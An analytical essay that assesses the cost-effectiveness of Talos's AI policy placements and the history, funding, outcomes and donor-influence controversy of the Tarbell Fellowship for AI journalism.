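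Talos's arguments mostly address the fellow's side. Conrad wrote that many placements turn into full-time jobs for people who "otherwise may not have entered the field", and Talos says it has found that placements greatly increase the chance of getting an important job in AI policy. It gives no data for either claim. A comparison of fellows with and without placements would be hard to interpret, because Talos gives the placements to its top fellows. The effect of the fellowship as a whole is hard to judge for the same reason, since someone chosen over thousands of other applicants probably had good prospects already.

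Talos could make a stronger case on the employer's side than it does. If the stipend created the post, there may be no other candidate during the placement. When the fellow later competes for an ordinary job, there usually is another candidate, so it matters how scarce suitable people are. The 80,000 Hours survey suggests that they are scarce in Europe, but Thomas-Walters cites a review by Weronika Żurek which suggests that junior staff in general are not. Żurek expects research fellowships to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026 alone, and thinks the field is short of senior people instead. Her estimate is about research, so it may not apply to policy in Brussels, but it supports Talos's decision to start recruiting mid-career people.

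### The price of a job

A rough calculation shows how much these questions matter. Suppose that the $114,411 paid for eight placements, and that fellows got permanent policy jobs at the rate of three in five that Hutchinson cited. That makes 4.8 jobs, at about $23,800 each. If half of those fellows would have found equivalent jobs anyway, each extra job cost $47,700. Other success rates change the result less than one might expect:

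| Share who get jobs | Jobs from eight placements | Cost per job | Cost per extra job, if half would have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 3.4 | $33,400 | $66,700 |
| 3 of 5 | 4.8 | $23,800 | $47,700 |
| 58 of 83 | 5.6 | $20,500 | $40,900 |

The share of jobs that fellows would have got anyway matters far more. If three in five fellows got jobs, and nine in ten of those jobs would have happened anyway, each extra job cost about $238,000. Nobody has published evidence that would help to tell whether that share is closer to half or nine-tenths.

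These figures also leave out the cost of the staff who ran the programme. Talos's later budgets give a better idea of the full cost. Talos planned to spend €2.5 million in 2026 and trains about 50 people a year through its main fellowship. That comes to €50,000 each, two and a half times the price it quotes for a placement. At its reported success rate, that is about €72,000 for each person who moves into AI policy or safety, or €143,000 if half of them would have done so anyway. These estimates somewhat overstate the cost of a junior fellow, because the budget also covers the new programme for senior professionals.

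## What became of the journalism programme?

The Tarbell Fellowship began in 2022 with a much broader aim than it has now. Training for Good (TFG) designed it for early-career journalists who wanted to cover subjects that could affect billions of people, such as global poverty, animal welfare and existential risks. For a year, fellows would receive a stipend, weekly online training and a call every fortnight with an experienced journalist. They would also attend two weeks of workshops and talks in Oxford. TFG accepted five of the more than 950 people who, by its count, applied for the first cohort.

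The original offer didn't mention a job at a newsroom, but TFG found jobs for four of the five fellows, three at *Time* and one at Coda. The fifth freelanced with *The New Yorker*. While raising money for 2024, Tarbell described what four of the five fellows were doing next. *Time* had hired one, who expected to cover global development, and the news site Semafor had hired another, who expected to cover nuclear policy and national security. A third had philanthropic funding to report on risks from AI, and the fourth was writing about intimate partner violence for *The New Yorker*. Tarbell added that the fourth fellow's article on nursing homes would probably lead to major new laws, but the article dates from 2022, before the fellowship started.

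So only one of the four planned to specialise in AI. That fitted the programme's aims in 2022, but from 2024 Tarbell supported only fellows who covered AI.

### From EAIF to Open Philanthropy

EAIF helped start the programme through its $593,334 budget grant from late 2022. The first fellows started a few months later, so EAIF probably paid a good part of their costs.

Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, which compiles grants from public sources, lists only one from EAIF, the $593,334. Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry, also titled *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, lists EAIF as a funder in 2023, without an amount. This is probably the same grant rather than a second one, listed under the year when TFG spent most of the money. Manifund credits the whole sum to Tarbell, which overstates EAIF's support for journalism, because the grant also paid for policy trainees and shared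 staff.

In September 2023 Open Philanthropy gave TFG $999,000 for the Tarbell Fellowship, general operating costs, and a longer stay for one fellow. It described the fellowship as a programme for journalists covering emerging technologies, "especially artificial intelligence", and made the grant as part of its work on global catastrophic risks. The fellowship dropped its other subjects within months. The new funder's priorities may have contributed to this, though TFG's founders were already interested in AI.

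Tarbell separated from TFG in practice before it did so legally. In 2024 it was asking for donations under its own name while operating legally as "Players Philanthropy Fund DBA Training for Good" (DBA means "doing business as"). The Players Philanthropy Fund is the US trust that had also held money for Charity Entrepreneurship's new charities. Crosson, previously the interim director of Talos, is now Tarbell's executive director. The organisation has 12 staff and calls itself the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism.

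Manifund counts about $26 million in grants to Tarbell since 2022. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave $23.1 million of this, or 89%. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $2.1 million, including $807,000 in September 2026. EAIF's share is about 2%, even counting its whole grant.

Tarbell has had little success with small donors. A fundraiser on Manifund's website in late 2025 brought in $28,650, although the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn gives, had offered to match donations up to $200,000. Tarbell returned all the money raised in September 2026 because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, the former head of FTX's sister trading firm, who had pleaded guilty to fraud.

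### A bigger and better paid fellowship

Fellows now spend about three months training in AI and journalism, then nine months reporting at a newsroom. The cohort grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Pay has also risen, according to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism's *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* (2025) and its current page for applicants, *Fellowship*.

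| Cohort | Fellows | Pay offered | Pay for senior fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | $35,000–50,000 | None offered |
| 2024 | 7 | Up to $50,000 | None offered |
| 2025 | 16 | Up to $70,000 | None offered |
| 2026 | 20 planned | $60,000–80,000 | $90,000–110,000 |
| 2027 | Not yet chosen | $75,000–120,000 | $115,000–135,000 |

The journalism fellowship is no longer just a way into a first job. Senior fellows in the 2027 cohort need at least seven years of experience, up from five the year before. The fellowship also costs far more than placing policy graduates. Even the 2024 stipend of $50,000 was about three and a half times what EAIF paid per policy placement, although the journalism fellowship lasts longer.

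Tarbell has added three other programmes: grants for individual reporting projects, residencies that give senior writers time for longer work, and Transformer, its own publication on AI. Journalists could receive grants of up to $15,000 in 2025 and up to $20,000 in the round announced in June 2026 (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*). One of the first residents, Nathaniel Popper, formerly of *The New York Times*, spent six months researching AI and then joined Bloomberg as an editor. Another, Shakeel Hashim, formerly news editor at *The Economist*, stayed to build Transformer, which had more than 6,000 subscribers by autumn 2025.

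Tarbell's targets have grown even faster than its programmes. In 2024 it aimed to support 1,000 high-quality stories on AI by 2029, and a year later it raised the target to 10,000 by 2030.

### How many became journalists?

By late 2025 the Tarbell Center had made 25 fellowship placements at newsrooms. It had also funded more than 25 reporting projects, including an investigation of the defence company Anduril and an *MIT Technology Review* series on AI's energy use. It reported that 42% of its full-time alumni had moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets.

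Tarbell did not say how many people that was, but it was probably five out of 12 (42%), because the 2023 and 2024 cohorts had 12 members in total and the 2025 fellows had not finished. With so few people, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 72%.

The figure is lower than the 70% that Talos reports for its policy fellows, but Tarbell seems to have used a stricter test. It did not count alumni who were freelancing, had moved into useful work outside journalism, or had stayed in their newsrooms for another year that Tarbell paid for. Journalism is also shrinking, and permanent jobs are scarce.

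Tarbell planned to take five fellows in 2024 and estimated a 60% chance that, five years later, at least one of them would be at a major newsroom and writing about AI at least a fifth of the time. That works out at about 17% per fellow, if their chances were equal and independent. The 42% already looks better, but it covers any subject and only the first year or two, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

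The best evidence on the quality of fellows' work comes from Marius Hobbhahn, who works on AI safety and has been a source for several of them. He wrote that they were often less experienced than other journalists but had read the research, asked critical questions and made far fewer factual errors. He is not neutral, since he recommended a $10,000 grant to Tarbell and works in the field that its donors support. But he was comparing fellows with other reporters who had interviewed him, and few of Tarbell's other supporters could make that comparison.

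Others doubted how much difference the money makes. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was generally favourable but noted there was already plenty of technology reporting and wasn't sure people who wanted to do it needed fellowships. Marcus Abramovitch, who also donated, worried that Tarbell wanted to grow very quickly and had not been especially cost-effective, though he admitted he had not calculated much.

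It is also hard to know whether a fellow adds a reporter to a newsroom or replaces one. NBC News announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after its Tarbell fellow arrived. A newsroom that is cutting staff has an obvious reason to want a reporter whose salary someone else pays, but the layoffs don't show that the fellow took anyone's job.

### Who pays the reporter?

Tarbell, whose donors worry about the risks of AI, pays people to write about it. Critics say this lets one side of a political argument buy news coverage. The dispute became public in late 2025, after a fellow at NBC News reported on OpenAI's treatment of its critics.

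NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits had received subpoenas in OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk. The nonprofits said the demands were too broad and looked like intimidation. One of the groups in the story was the Future of Life Institute, which also funds Tarbell. Tani (2025) reported in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC about who was paying the reporter, and that NBC then quietly added a disclosure.

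OpenAI had a good point about disclosure. According to Manifund, the institute has given Tarbell $150,000, less than 1% of Tarbell's total funding. There is no sign that it influenced the story, but readers should have known about the connection from the start. Tani writes that OpenAI objected to the funding, not the story, and the company declined to comment when he asked.

Crosson replied that Tarbell keeps a strict firewall between its donors and its fellows' work, and that it never directs coverage, assignments or angles. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media told Tani that fellows answer to editors at the host newsroom. Coefficient Giving also said it has no part in coverage decisions. Nobody has produced an example of Tarbell or a donor changing a story.

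By the usual standards of nonprofit news, Tarbell's record is mixed. In an article on ethical funding for such newsrooms, Columbia Journalism Review quotes a representative of the Institute for Nonprofit News who considers financial transparency essential but thinks the fear of donors influencing coverage is overblown. An editor at another newsroom says reporters there do not speak to funders at all. Tarbell publishes a list of its funders and refuses anonymous donations above $10,000. However, a reader of NBC's website had no reason to look at that list, so the newsroom has to disclose the connection in the article. Such disclosure matters more for Tarbell than for most funders of journalism because its donors are often part of the story.

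### What the firewall leaves out

A firewall protects individual stories, but donors can still influence coverage by choosing which reporters to pay for and what subject they cover.

Tarbell says it chooses fellows for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". In its call for applications, though, it seeks people who are "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence". A journalist who considers transformative AI a marketing slogan could meet that description, but is less likely to apply. In its 2025 appeal to donors, Tarbell also listed journalists' scepticism about the technology as one reason newsrooms would fail to cover it urgently enough. It said few journalists had looked closely at the evidence for AI risks, and it wanted AI covered at least as urgently as climate change.

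None of this contradicts what Crosson says about editorial independence. Tarbell can leave every story to the host newsroom and still expect better informed reporters to take the risks more seriously. Its donors presumably expect the same. Whether that is a problem depends largely on whether the risks are exaggerated. If they are, Tarbell is helping to spread the exaggeration rather than paying for expertise that newsrooms lack.

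The Washington Examiner reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows, the obvious place to look for a slant, and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most common topics. It gave no counts and did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters at the same outlets, so its review can't show that Tarbell changed their coverage. The stories it listed also covered cheating, bigotry in AI models and data centres' energy use, which are common complaints about AI rather than particular concerns of effective altruists. It also found some positive stories, and pointed out that negative headlines attract more readers, which would push any reporter towards negative stories.

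Tani's assessment is more useful because he gives both sides some credit. He writes that fellows have produced real scoops, and that some of their work was positive about AI or critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. The criticism of Anthropic is the better sign of independence, since Tani describes Tarbell's largest donor as having ties to that company. But he also advises editors to think twice before accepting journalists paid by an organisation with a point of view. His own employer, Semafor, hired one of the first five fellows, but in 2025 it ended another's placement after several weeks without publishing any of their work.

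Transformer is different because its staff work for Tarbell and have no outside editor. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* sets out some core views, invites disagreement on other matters, and names Coefficient Giving as the main funder while claiming editorial independence from it. Readers can judge an openly opinionated publication more easily than a news story with an undisclosed donor.

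### Ten million dollars for newsrooms

The dispute does not seem to have deterred newsrooms. By October 2026 Tarbell's partners included NPR, CBS News, CNBC and *USA Today*. That month Tarbell announced that it would give at least $10 million directly to newsrooms and other media projects by the end of 2027, twenty times the $500,000 it had planned for a pilot in 2026. The first two recipients are NPR's Power and Influence team, which gets $250,000, and *Machine Gods*, a new show by the technology journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose in partnership with NPR, which gets $480,000 (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*).

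Recipients make all editorial decisions, but Tarbell sets the priorities. These include investigations of leading AI companies and their lobbying, reports on AI incidents, and coverage of AI's effects on jobs and its "transformative potential". The grants also create a stronger incentive to please the funder than the fellowship does, because a fellow usually leaves after nine months, whereas a recipient whose show depends on a large grant will probably want another.

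Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, again drew attention to the politics, describing Tarbell as "close to the AI safety movement". AI companies are funding journalism too. A week earlier, Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*, reported that OpenAI was doubling its support for a programme that helps newsrooms use AI, with half of the new money in cash and half in credits for OpenAI's own products. Learning to use a company's products is different from reporting on the company, but a newsroom that takes OpenAI's money has a conflict of interest to disclose when it covers OpenAI, as NBC did with Tarbell.
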